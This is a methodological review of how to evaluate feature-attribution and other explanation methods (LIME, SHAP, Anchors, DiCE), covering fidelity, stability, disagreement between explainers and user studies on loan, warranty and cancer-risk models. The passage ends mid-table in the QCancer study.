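If an explanation correctly ranks income first, changing income should affect the score more than changing any other feature. In the loan model, the applicant's score falls more when she loses her steady income than when she loses her good credit history. LIME and SHAP both rank income first, so both pass this check. When a model has more features, researchers remove them one at a time, starting at the top of the ranking, and plot the change in the model's output or its error. If the ranking is good, this deletion curve should be steep at the start.

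Most models can't accept a row with a missing value, so "removing" a feature means substituting another value. The substitute may produce an applicant who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job, and the model's score may then be meaningless. Baer and colleagues note that the results depend on how researchers alter the features and can differ between predicted classes, and that different versions of the test can give conflicting results. Retraining the model without the top features avoids the substitution, but then the test evaluates a different model from the one in the study.

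The test can also fail a correct explanation. Suppose that either steady income or a good credit history is enough for loan approval, and an applicant has both. Removing one doesn't change the decision, so an explanation that correctly cites that feature fails the test. Researchers can catch this by removing features in pairs, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features.

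Artificial data with planted features provides a known answer to check explanations against. However, according to Baer and colleagues, a model can be accurate without relying on the planted features. A correct explanation of such a model would get a low score.

### Running the explainer again

Patel measured how much LIME and Kernel SHAP vary from run to run on the same case, with 5,000 samples per LIME explanation and 1,500 per SHAP explanation. Between two runs, the median correlation of the feature rankings was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, where 1 means an identical order. LIME's attribution for age, as a share of the whole explanation, varied about five times as much as SHAP's.

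Researchers can also use these repeat runs to check whether other differences are larger than random variation. Patel tested six ways of grouping ages into bands. In four of them, LIME's attribution for age changed no more than it did when only the random seed changed. Without the repeat runs, a researcher might have reported those changes as effects of the grouping. SHAP's attribution changed by more than its own random variation in all six.

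The stability a study needs depends on what participants will see. In every version of Patel's experiment, the typical explanation kept the same top three features. But SHAP's attribution for age changed by clearly more than random variation for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the grouping, while the predicted class stayed the same. The bars in a chart would have changed length, even though a sentence naming the top three features would hardly have changed. A study that compares these two formats should therefore check the stability of both the attribution values and the feature order.

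Stability says nothing about correctness, though. An explainer that gave every applicant the same five bars would pass this check perfectly.

### Comparing explainers with each other

Two explainers can disagree about the most important feature even when neither has made a mistake. Suppose a bank uses this model:

score = 0.1 + 0.08 × income in tens of thousands of dollars + 0.02 × years in current job

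The average applicant earns $50,000 and has four years in the job, which gives an average score of 0.58. One applicant also earns $50,000 but has ten years in the job, and scores 0.70. With the average as its reference, SHAP gives her income nothing, because it is exactly average. LIME without binning reports how steeply the score changes with each feature, multiplied by how much that feature typically varies. If the typical variation is $20,000 for income and three years for time in the job, the results are these:

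| Explainer | Income | Years in job | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0 | 0.12 | Years in job |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.06 | Income |

SHAP correctly shows what sets the applicant apart from the average applicant, and LIME correctly shows which features her score is most sensitive to. A loan officer who saw only the SHAP chart could wrongly conclude that the model ignores income.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about such conflicts, and 21 said they had often run into them. Almost all thought the raw numbers from different explainers weren't comparable, so they looked at whether the top features, their order and their signs matched. The researchers turned these criteria into six measures. For example, feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common,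 and rank agreement includes only shared features in the same position. In the example above, feature agreement is 0 when *k* = 1 and 1 when *k* = 2, while rank agreement is 0 for both.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six explainers, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on several datasets. One was COMPAS, which has seven features describing criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. Random sampling probably didn't cause this, because the researchers used enough samples for the explanations to settle. Feature agreement for the top five looked somewhat better, but any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three, so the lowest possible score was 0.6. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features.

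They also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies, most of whom had used explainers in their work, and asked which one they would rely on. About a third of the reasons given concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another 32% were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered such conflicts at work, only two suggested measuring correctness. If specialists often choose the explanation that seems more plausible, loan officers are unlikely to do better.

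Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because the methods rest on different assumptions. A comparison is much more informative when the results should match. For a model with few features, researchers can compute exact SHAP values and compare them with Kernel SHAP's estimates for the same reference data. A large difference indicates a problem.

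Explainers can agree and still be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explainers agree more. For a model trained this way, a high agreement score may reflect the training rather than the correctness of the explanations. LIME and Kernel SHAP also both query the model on unrealistic cases. Patel cites earlier work showing that someone can exploit this shared weakness to build a biased model for which both explainers produce harmless-looking explanations.

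### What attributions cannot show

Even a correctly computed attribution may not answer the reader's question. Suppose a model's only feature is account balance. SHAP attributes the whole difference between an applicant's score and the average to her balance, so if she scores 0.7 and the average is 0.5, the balance gets +0.2. It gets the same value whether the score keeps rising with the balance or peaks at a balance just below hers and then falls, so the applicant can't tell from it whether saving more would raise her score.

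Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. It covers methods with two properties. Completeness is another name for local accuracy, the adding-up property. Linearity means that, if a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls as a feature increases near the applicant's value. Whatever rule they use,

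worst-case accuracy on rising models + worst-case accuracy on falling models ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves a total of 1. The proof uses models that behave in any chosen way near the applicant and differently further away, with the distant behavior adjusted until the attributions match.

The theorem assumes that the reference data includes cases outside the applicant's neighbourhood and that the model can take many shapes, as neural networks can, so it doesn't apply to a model known to be linear. It also describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of several real datasets and checking whether attributions showed which direction of change would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple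 tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

They advise defining the question first and then answering it by running the model on many altered inputs. Researchers should produce the answer key for a user study in the same way. For example, if participants have to say whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score, the researcher should run the model with higher incomes. The researcher should also check that the explanation contains enough information to answer the question.

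*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. If income and account balance rise and fall together, two equally accurate models may rely on them in opposite orders. A faithful ranking may then change when a bank retrains its model, while a stable ranking would be wrong for one of the models. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. Researchers should therefore keep the exact model they explained, because a retrained model may need new explanations even if it is just as accurate.

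### How much correctness readers need

In the experiment by Baer and colleagues introduced earlier, each plot was a randomly wandering line of 200 points. A stretch of 30 points contained an added peak, which meant class A, or an added valley, which meant class B. The highlighting showed where to look but not which class to choose, so participants had to learn the rule during the 20 training trials. To make an explanation less correct, the researchers slid the highlighting sideways without changing its appearance. Each participant saw only one level of correctness.

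| Overlap with the true region | Mean accuracy on the 20 test trials | Difference from 100%, in points (95% interval) | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | – | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers decided in advance that a drop of 10 points, or two more errors in 20 trials, would matter. Between 100% and 85% overlap, the estimated drop was 6.6 points, but they could neither confirm a drop nor rule out a large one. Between 85% and 70%, accuracy did fall, by 8.1 points, only slightly more than the estimate for the previous step. Between 70% and 55%, they could rule out a drop of 10 points. The results therefore don't show that 85% overlap is good enough.

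The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the classifier, rather than slightly lowering everyone's score. Only 12 of the 23 successful participants could describe the pattern correctly afterwards.

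Researchers would not have identified the poor explanations from participants' own ratings. At 55% overlap, 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the explanations were fully correct. Ratings correlated modestly with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the explanations were fully correct, but most correlations were close to zero at lower levels of correctness.

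The tight control that made this comparison possible also leaves much untested. The study used a simulated classifier that always followed the true rule, not a trained model, so a correct explanation was right about both the classifier and the task. A real lending model can be wrong, and then a correct explanation describes bad reasoning. The errors in the highlighting were all sideways shifts of one region, whereas LIME and SHAP can produce scattered or systematically biased errors. Overlap is also a different measure from R² or a deletion curve, so these results can't be used to set a pass mark for those checks. Because every participant saw some explanation, the near-chance scores at 70% and 55% could mean either that the highlighting was useless or that it drew attention away from the right place.

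### Technical checks and surveys at a car manufacturer

Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, combined technical checks with surveys of the intended users. Their decision-support system recommends what share of a repair's cost, from 0% to 100%, BMW should pay voluntarily (as "goodwill") when the warranty doesn't cover it. In a first survey, 36 assessors, business specialists and IT specialists rated several types of explanation, and attributions did best. The team then used Kernel SHAP to explain the recommendations for labour and parts.

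To test stability, the researchers made small changes to 100 cases, such as changing the mileage by up to 100 or the vehicle's age by a month, and counted how often the result changed.

| What changed | Labour | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 1% | 0% |
| Top two features | 4% | 0% |
| Top three features | 12% | 18% |
| Top five features | 47% | 53% |

Haas and colleagues judged this stable enough, mainly because the recommendations and the top two features rarely changed. But the written explanations could list about four features for a payment and four against it, in order of importance, so the top-five figures matter more for that display, and they are not reassuring. Some of the changes may also have come from Kernel SHAP's random sampling. Repeat runs on unaltered cases would have shown whether they did.

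The team also drew deletion curves for 578 cases. The model's error rose clearly when they replaced the top feature, and kept rising before it levelled off. This gives the rankings some support, but the test shares Kernel SHAP's main assumption, because both replace absent features with random draws from the data. Replacing features in random order would have given a useful comparison, since error tends to rise whichever features go first. The researchers ran no experiment on fidelity. They relied on SHAP values adding up correctly, which cannot show whether the credit went to the right features.

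In a second survey, 23 people compared two written and two graphical versions of the explanations. About half preferred a text that contrasted the reasons for a payment with the reasons for a smaller one. None of the participants could have discovered the unstable rankings, because each explanation looked complete on its own. The preference for text surprised the researchers, who could not have predicted it from the technical checks.

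The typical participant also agreed that the explanations increased their trust and that they would follow a recommendation because of its explanation. The survey didn't test whether participants would follow only good recommendations. Haas and colleagues warn that greater trust may lead to overreliance.

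## Making four explainers' representations comparable: a loan study step by step

The survey at the car manufacturer compared several displays of one explainer's output. Comparing several explainers is harder, because each software library draws explanations in its own style and readers may be responding to the style. Meza Martínez took LIME, SHAP, Anchors and DiCE through three rounds of redesign to reduce this problem, then compared the final displays in a laboratory with an eye-tracker. Meza Martinez, Nadj and colleagues (2023) also published the study as a journal article, *Does this Explanation Help?*

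### The loan data and the model

Participants read about an AI system that recommends approving or rejecting bank loans. The cases came from the German Credit dataset, a public collection of 1,000 loans with 20 features each, such as the amount, the account balance and the length of employment. Meza Martínez removed two features, "personal status and sex" and "foreign worker", because many countries forbid lenders to use them, and gave the remaining features clearer names and descriptions.

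The dataset contains 700 good loans and 300 bad ones, which the study presents as approvals and rejections. A model trained on such uneven data tends to predict the larger class too often, so Meza Martínez added artificial rejected applications to the training data. The neural network reached an accuracy of 77%, seven percentage points higher than a model that approves everyone. Of the applications it rejected, 60% were labelled as rejections in the dataset.

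The online participants' main task was forward simulation, or predicting the model's decision. People can still do this when the model is mediocre, but common sense will sometimes lead them to the wrong answer. Someone who correctly judges that an applicant is a good risk gets no point if the model would have rejected her.

### What the three rounds changed

The four libraries' default displays differ in almost every visible way. LIME shows a bar chart of weights. SHAP shows a single line of arrows leading from a base value to the model's output. Anchors lists conditions with their precision (95.4% in one example), and DiCE shows a table of altered applications. If people did better with the Anchors list than with the SHAP arrows, the cause could be the rule, the smaller amount of information or the simpler layout.

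SHAP's colours show whether a feature raises or lowers the score, so a colour that is good news for the applicant in a chart of her approval probability is bad news in a chart of her rejection probability.

Before each round, data scientists (three the first time, two after that) and three human-computer interaction researchers met to find such differences and decide which ones they could remove.

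| | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Simplified bars for eight features; blue for approval, red for rejection | Five features | Seven features; weights as percentages |
| SHAP | Same bars and colours, plus a stacked bar and two probabilities | Five features | Seven features; always the probability of rejection |
| Anchors | Table with conditions on the left and the prediction on the right | Clearer heading that all conditions must hold | Conditions listed under one sentence |
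| DiCE | Table with the nearest counterfactual only | Same table | Three counterfactuals, aligned with the application's details |

The group also considered drawing rules and counterfactuals as bars, with bars of equal length for each feature. This would have made all four displays look alike, but the group rejected it because readers might think that each feature had a separate influence. Suppose a rule is "steady income and good credit history → approve". Two equal bars would suggest that steady income alone gets an applicant halfway to approval, but the rule doesn't apply to someone who meets only one condition. Similarly, an applicant who makes only one of the two changes in a counterfactual may still be rejected.

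This objection also applies to SHAP's bars, since a SHAP value isn't a separate effect either. But SHAP computes a number for each feature, whereas equal bars for a rule would show numbers that Anchors never produced. Tables were the better choice, even though they left a visible difference between the two pairs of explainers.

Nine university graduates tried the first designs. Three of them pointed out that showing eight features for LIME and SHAP might be unfair, since the Anchors rules and DiCE counterfactuals contained fewer. Across the dataset, the rules averaged 3.34 features and the counterfactuals 2.96. For the second round, Meza Martínez cut LIME and SHAP to five features and used only loan applications for which Anchors and DiCE gave three to five.

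That selection made the displays more alike, but it excluded applicants whom Anchors would explain with a one-condition rule and those near the decision boundary, where its rules can become very long. The results of round two therefore apply to explanations of medium length.

In round three, Meza Martínez looked for ways to add information to every display, because several participants had asked to see more of the features behind a decision. Three DiCE counterfactuals together contained about seven features, so LIME and SHAP were also set to show seven, which needed only a change of setting. The final Anchors display still contained fewer features than the others, because a higher precision threshold would have produced longer rules that covered fewer people, and several rules for one applicant might have contradicted each other.

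Some of these redesigns changed the content as well as the representation. One counterfactual and three counterfactuals are different explanations, so the "DiCE" results in rounds two and three don't measure quite the same thing. LIME's percentages also omit the absolute size of the weights. For the applicant in the earlier worked example, LIME gave income 0.5 and credit history 0.3, which become 62.5% and 37.5%. Weights of 0.05 and 0.03 would give the same percentages, even though those features would hardly affect the score.

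### Round two: Anchors ahead of SHAP, but close to guessing

In the second round, 258 people took part through a crowdsourcing site. Meza Martínez removed 23 whose answers matched other participants' word for word, which left 235. Each person saw only one explainer. They first studied eight applications, four approved and four rejected, each with the model's decision and an explanation. They then predicted the decision for eight new applications, again four of each, without any explanation.

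The table gives the average scores, with 95% intervals calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Trust and understandability are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Explainer | People | Correct predictions out of 8 | Trust | Understandability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 58 | 4.31 (3.98 to 4.64) | 5.04 | 4.92 |
| DiCE | 60 | 3.95 (3.62 to 4.28) | 5.07 | 5.20 |
| LIME | 60 | 3.88 (3.52 to 4.24) | 5.03 | 4.99 |
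| SHAP | 57 | 3.52 (3.15 to 3.89) | 5.23 | 5.17 |

The Anchors group did significantly better than the SHAP group, and no other pair differed significantly. But ratings of trust and understandability were about the same in all four groups. Meza Martínez suggests that people could use the rules on new loan applications because it is clear whom a rule covers.

Someone who tossed a coin would average 4 out of 8, and so would someone who answered "approve" every time. The Anchors group's interval just includes 4, so even this group, which scored best, may have been guessing. The SHAP group's interval lies entirely below 4, so that group did slightly worse than chance. These results therefore don't show that Anchors helps people predict the model.

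A group can score below chance if its members have learned something misleading. The layout of the SHAP charts may have misled participants. In this round, the charts showed the probability of whichever decision the model had made, so features that favoured approval pointed one way in some charts and the opposite way in others. Three participants complained about this. Common sense may also have misled people, because the model sometimes counted apparently good qualities against applicants. Or the choice of the eight test applications may, by chance, have put SHAP readers at a disadvantage. The intervals above allow for chance differences between people, but not for the choice of applications, which was the same for everyone.

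### Round three: similar cases, similar scores

Anchors seemed to have an advantage because its rules also apply to new applications, and Meza Martínez wanted to control for this. An algorithm sorted the dataset into 13 clusters of similar applications, and all the cases for round three came from the cluster with the highest average predicted risk of rejection. The idea was that any explainer's local explanations should also apply to new cases that resemble the old ones.

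Of 261 new participants, 252 passed the attention checks. They averaged 5.73 correct predictions with Anchors, 5.39 with DiCE, 5.90 with LIME and 5.54 with SHAP. These differences were not significant, and neither were those in trust, understandability or satisfaction. Meza Martínez concludes that the clustering had offset the advantage of Anchors. This is plausible, but the displays had also changed between the rounds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the new cases from that of the redesign. A non-significant result also doesn't show that the four explainers are equally good. LIME moved from third place to first and DiCE from second to last, which mostly shows that neither round's ranking can support much of a conclusion.

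The changes between rounds were much larger than the differences between explainers. Participants' correct predictions of the model rose from an average of 3.92 to 5.64, but their average ratings fell from 5.09 to 3.71 for trust and from 5.07 to 4.03 for understandability. Meza Martínez attributes the lower ratings to the selection of riskier applications.

### How the choice of cases can make or remove a better explainer

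The small loan model described earlier shows how this can happen. The bank approves everyone with a steady income and refuses everyone else, although a good credit history also raises the score. Anchors gives the rules "steady income → approve" and "no steady income → refuse". For an applicant with both qualities, SHAP and LIME show a long bar for income and a shorter one for credit history.

Suppose a researcher tests readers on four applicants who have both qualities and four who have neither. The rules and the bars both point to the right answers, so the two groups should score about the same. Now suppose four applicants have only a steady income and four have only a good credit history. Readers of the rules still know every answer, while readers of the bars can see that income matters more but have to guess whether either quality is enough alone. Both tests use the same model and explanations,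 and both have four approvals and four refusals, but only the second would show Anchors to be better.

A third set of cases could put Anchors at a disadvantage. In Ribeiro and colleagues' lending data, the rules applied to fewer than a third of loans. If a researcher happened to test people on the remaining loans, the Anchors group would have to guess, while people who saw bar charts would still have some idea of which features matter.

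If rules carry over to more applicants than attributions do, that is a real benefit of Anchors, and choosing cases that cancel it, as in round three, removes part of what the study set out to compare. If the cases in round two happened to suit the rules, they exaggerated the benefit. Researchers can avoid both problems by deciding which applicants the explanations are for, such as everyone who applies to the bank in a typical month, and drawing the test cases from them at random. A researcher who wants to use similar cases can add them as a second test and report both.

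Similar cases also make the task easier for someone who ignores the explanations. Participants saw the model's decision for each application during training, so they could look for the most similar training case and copy its decision. No group in either round worked without explanations, so the study can't show how much of the 5.64 came from this. Without such a group, the similar ratings across groups also don't support Meza Martínez's conclusion that all four displays help people understand the system.

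It is also unclear whether 5.64 should be compared with 4. According to the dissertation's general description of the online rounds, each stage had four approved and four rejected applications, but according to its account of round three, the selected applications were more likely to be rejected. These can both be true if Meza Martínez took four of each from a cluster that leaned towards rejection. Chance would then still be 4, and all four groups did clearly better. But if six of the eight test applications were rejections, someone who always answered "reject" would score 6, more than any group's average. A study should report the exact number of approvals and rejections in the test, and the score someone would get by always giving the more common answer.

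### Nineteen people in front of an eye-tracker

In the online rounds, each person saw only one explainer and so could not compare it with the others. For the laboratory experiment, Meza Martínez recruited 22 people, nearly all of them students, and had usable recordings for 19. Each person saw all four displays in random order, with one approved and one rejected application for each. Participants rated and ranked the displays and were then interviewed. They did no forward simulation this time.

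The eye-tracker could not tell apart glances at elements that were close together, so Meza Martínez changed the displays again, adding space between the elements and cutting the features shown for LIME and SHAP from seven to six.

| Explainer | Satisfaction (1–7) | Usefulness (0–10) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 5.06 | 5.08 | 1.84 |
| DiCE | 4.45 | 5.30 | 2.47 |
| LIME | 5.03 | 6.50 | 2.74 |
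| SHAP | 5.64 | 7.08 | 2.95 |

The dissertation contradicts itself on how to read the ranks. A lower rank is better according to a note in the results table, which would make Anchors the favourite, but the caption of the chart showing the same ranks treats a higher rank as a stronger preference. The caption is almost certainly right, because the interview results describe Anchors as the least preferred explainer and the usefulness ratings follow the same order as the ranks. The abstract of *Does this Explanation Help?* also reports that users do not necessarily prefer simple explanations, which would be an unlikely summary if they had preferred the shortest display.

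Participants ranked SHAP highest and Anchors lowest, but the evidence for this order is weak. The ranks differed significantly overall (p = 0.049), but no two explainers differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The overall difference in usefulness ratings fell just short of significance (p = 0.066), and satisfaction did not differ significantly.

Meza Martinez and colleagues also report that personal characteristics strongly influence preferences. Women rated Anchors and DiCE more useful than men did, while men gave higher ratings to LIME and SHAP. Only six of the 19 participants were women, and the analysis tested several characteristics at once, so these results are better treated as a hypothesis for a larger study.

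### Simple rules, detailed bars and what people misread

In the interviews, 59% of participants called the Anchors explanations simple and easy to understand. Five people said SHAP had confused them at first. Yet participants rated SHAP more useful than Anchors, partly because seven people valued seeing a probability, which no other display had. Several participants thought the best choice depended on the reader. Four said LIME and SHAP would suit bank employees, who need to know how much each feature counts. Six said counterfactuals would be very useful to rejected applicants. One participant found it "rather useless" for approved applicants to learn how they could have been rejected.

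One response to this tension is to let readers choose. *IXAII* (Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch, 2025) describes an interface that offers all four explainers, with views for five groups of users and a choice of content and format. That may well be the better product, but it would make a comparison harder because people who choose the SHAP chart may differ from those who choose the rule.

The interviews also revealed misreadings that the ratings could not have shown. Six people thought the system looked only at the features in the Anchors rule. Two people saw a loophole in which an approved applicant could lose her job and still get the loan, because the rule didn't mention employment. One person concluded that the system wasn't AI.

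The researchers' own wording encourages what Meza Martínez treats as misinterpretations. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Explainability* page, which describes the four final displays, changing features outside the rule cannot change the recommendation. An anchor doesn't guarantee that. At 95% precision, up to one in twenty of the sampled applicants who meet the conditions gets a different decision, and unemployed applicants might be among them. If participants read a similar description, they could reasonably have inferred the loophole. A sentence such as "this rule holds for about 95% of similar applicants" would be more accurate and might have prevented that inference.

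Three people noticed that LIME's charts for some approved applications had more bars pointing to rejection than to approval. On average, only 2.25 of the six features in LIME's charts for approved applications favoured approval. The charts left out the constant in LIME's simple model. If the constant is 0.7 and the contributions add up to −0.1, the prediction is 0.6, an approval, even if most of the bars point to rejection. SHAP's display avoided this problem by showing its starting point.

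The percentages introduced in round three didn't help either. Two people in the previous round had asked whether the original numbers were percentages, and the redesign cleared that up. But four participants now objected that the percentages had no real unit, and five didn't understand how the system had calculated them or why some were so large.

The university's page describes SHAP's starting point, the base probability, as the share of past applications that the bank rejected. The display showed 0.35, but only 30% of the loans in the data are in the "rejected" class. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction for its reference data, and the model had trained on extra rejections. The caption should describe the base probability as that average, even though the five-point difference may not matter to a reader.

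Some confusion was unrelated to the displays. In the interviews, 31% of participants were surprised that having paid back all previous loans counted against applicants. Meza Martínez notes that 56% of the rejected applications have this value and concludes that the model learned to associate it with rejection. But about 52% of the approved applications have it too, so the association in the data is weak. The value's label may also be wrong. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) page, which offers a corrected version of the dataset, warns that the widely used version has "severe errors in the coding information". If this feature is among those affected, participants were right to be puzzled, and redesigning the displays would not have helped them.

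### What gaze time can and cannot mean

Eye-tracking showed that participants spent the least time on approved applications explained by Anchors, significantly less than on four of the other seven combinations of explainer and decision. For approved applications, the Anchors rules had only two conditions on average, while DiCE's counterfactuals contained almost 12 changes in total. A difference in gaze time between these two displays therefore mostly reflects how much there was to read. Meza Martínez suggests that Anchors may need less mental effort, but says it is unclear whether its simplicity improves understanding.

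Gaze data are more informative about where people looked within a display. The share of fixations on the explanation was 11 percentage points lower with DiCE than with LIME, and 14 points lower than with SHAP. The rest fell on the table of application details, where readers had to look up the old values because the counterfactuals showed only the new ones. A designer can fix this by printing the old value beside the new one, as the DiCE table did in rounds one and two.

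People also looked less at the third counterfactual than at the first two, and Meza Martínez recommends dropping it. That would shorten the display, but the third counterfactual was always in the last column, and people may have stopped reading by then whatever it contained. Showing the counterfactuals in random order would separate the effect of position from the effect of content.

People may look at part of a display for a long time because they find it interesting, useful or confusing. Participants looked a lot at the probabilities in the SHAP display. In the interviews, some praised these numbers as a helpful reference, and one asked what the numbers really meant. We can't tell from the heatmap whether participants looked at them because they were useful or because they were confusing. Participants weren't asked questions about the model, so Meza Martínez also couldn't check whether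 those who looked longer at some part of a display understood more.

*When recommendations are explainable* (2026) describes a design that comes closer to doing this. It combines eye-tracking with measures of understanding and trust in a recommender system, includes a control group that sees no explanation, and treats visual attention as a possible step between the explanation and its effect. The researchers still don't control where participants look, so a link between gaze and understanding may arise because people who already understand more look in different places.

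### Whether readers know the features

Matching colours and layout does little to make displays comparable if one of them contains features that people don't recognise. The four displays in the loan study drew on the same set of features but didn't all show the same ones. If an unfamiliar feature appeared among LIME's six bars but not in a two-condition rule, LIME would seem harder to understand.

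In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) measured this familiarity directly, using a scale of eight statements about a single feature. One statement is "I know what this feature measures", and another concerns how easily people can tell a high value from a low one. About 30 people rated each feature in two datasets, one on customers who leave a telephone company and one on signs of smoking in medical data.

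The researchers then trained two models for each dataset. One used the five most informative features. The other used the five most understandable from a shortlist of eight or nine informative ones. In the medical data this replaced two blood measurements, Gtp and serum creatinine, with age and weight. The second model was about as accurate as the first in both datasets. (Limiting the medical model to five features did seem to have a cost, since a model with all 24 had a balanced accuracy of 83%, against about 75% for both short versions.)

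A simple procedure turned the SHAP values of each model into sentences. When 59 people rated the sentences one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, sentences with understandable features scored only 1.03 points higher than sentences without them in the telephone data and 0.08 points higher in the medical data. Neither difference was significant. When another 60 people saw two sentences about the same case and chose the one they understood better, they chose the version with understandable features an estimated 64.5% of the time for the telephone data and about 71.5% for the medical data.

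The direct choice was probably more sensitive, because some participants rated much more generously than others. Familiar features therefore seem to matter to readers, but the study measured which sentence people felt they understood better and did not test their actual understanding. Rossberg and colleagues recommend testing this in future work.

Their scale can also serve as a check before a study that compares displays. The first five statements, which concern knowledge of the feature, are the relevant ones for matching displays. The last three concern whether the feature is important, appropriate and fair to use. Those first five would not catch every problem. Participants in the loan study knew what paying back previous loans meant, but it still puzzled them because they expected it to count in the applicant's favour.

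### A checklist for matching representations

Researchers can go through these points before the first participant sees a display. If they can't remove a difference, as with the length of Anchors' rules, they should report its size.

| Point to match | Check |
|---|---|
| Colour | Each colour stands for the same decision in every display and every case |
| Direction | All charts explain the same output, such as the probability of rejection |
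| Amount of information | Count features, numbers and words per display, separately for approvals and rejections |
| Numbers | Each number has a unit that readers can explain back; starting values and constants are visible |
| Case details | Every display has the same table of application details, and readers needn't look up old values elsewhere |
| Confidence | Either all displays include the model's probability or none do |
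| Instructions | Each description states the limits of the explanation, such as a rule's precision |
| Content | Any redesign that adds, removes or converts information counts as a new explanation, and earlier results don't carry over to it |
| Cases | The rule for choosing them doesn't depend on any explainer's output, or the report describes how it does |
| Test | The report gives the number of approvals and rejections, the score for the best fixed answer, and how many test cases each training rule covers |
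| Features | People like the intended readers have rated the features in each display, and average familiarity is similar across displays |

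## Separating the effect of content from the effect of representation

Meza Martínez's redesigns made four explainers look more alike, but each still had only one display. Standard software also tends to tie content to representation. In *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, Delaunay (2024) found that eight explanation toolkits usually present attributions as graphics, and rules and counterfactuals as text. A crossed design separates the two effects by showing every content in every representation.

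### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a researcher gives 200 loan officers either attributions or counterfactuals, as charts or as text, with 50 people in each of the four groups. Everyone then answers 12 questions about the model. These are made-up average scores:

| | Chart | Text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Counterfactual | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Average | 5.5 | 8.5 | 7 |

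The main effect of content is the difference between the row averages, here 2 points in favour of counterfactuals. The main effect of representation is the difference between the column averages, here 3 points in favour of text. An interaction means that the effect of one depends on the other. Text adds 2 points for attributions (7 − 5) and 4 points for counterfactuals (10 − 6), so the interaction is 4 − 2 = 2 points. Without an interaction, the counterfactual text would have scored 8 (6 + 2).

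A researcher who tested only the default outputs would compare the attribution chart's 5 with the counterfactual text's 10. How much of that 5-point gap comes from content? Changing the content first raises the score by 1 point (5 to 6), but changing it after the representation raises it by 3 (7 to 10). The average of the two is 2, which is the main effect. (SHAP divides a score between two features in the same way.)

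Main effects can also be zero when representation matters a great deal. Suppose attributions score 8 as charts and 5 as text, while counterfactuals score 5 as charts and 8 as text. Both explanation types and both representations average 6.5, but presenting either explanation in its worse form lowers the score by 3 points. Researchers should therefore publish the score for every combination of explanation type and representation.

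Estimating an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many participants, because an interaction is a difference between two differences. In this example, if individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 0.28 points for each main effect and 0.57 for the interaction.

### The QCancer study and its missing cell

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested three of the four cells. They used QCancer, a regression model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, and explained its predictions with SHAP and with a simpler attribution method called Occlusion-1. Occlusion-1 sets one feature to a baseline value, leaves the others unchanged and records the change in the prediction:

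value of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline)

For the loan applicant with a score of 0.9 and the all-zero reference, Occlusion-1 gives income a value of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and credit history a value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. SHAP gave them 0.45 and 0.25. The Occlusion-1 values add up to 1, although her score is only 0.7 above the reference score, because each value includes the whole interaction between the two features. But a reader can subtract either value on its own from her score and get the correct score without that feature. Without steady income, for example, she would get 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

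One fictional patient in the study was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, difficulty swallowing and loss of appetite. Her estimated risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer was 31.9%, and the baseline was a healthy 40-year-old woman. Occlusion-1 assigned 30.8 percentage points to difficulty swallowing, meaning that the estimate would have been about 1.1% without that symptom. It assigned 28.7 points to her age. The six displayed values add up to 108 points, more than three times her total risk, so a reader who treated them as shares of the risk would be misled.

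Participants saw the SHAP values only as a bar chart. They saw the Occlusion-1 values either as a bar chart or as a list of phrases such as "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%". Each person saw explanations for four patients, two with the SHAP chart and two with one of the Occlusion-1 displays, and rated how well they understood each one from 0 to 10. The analysis included 94 members of the public and 69 medical students.

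| Difference in rated understanding (95% interval) | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Both Occlusion-1 displays minus SHAP chart | 0.45 (0.16 to 0.73) | 0.58 (0.18 to 0.98) |
| Occlusion-1 chart minus SHAP chart | 0.04 (−0.37 to 0.45) | 0.51 (−0.07 to 1.09) |
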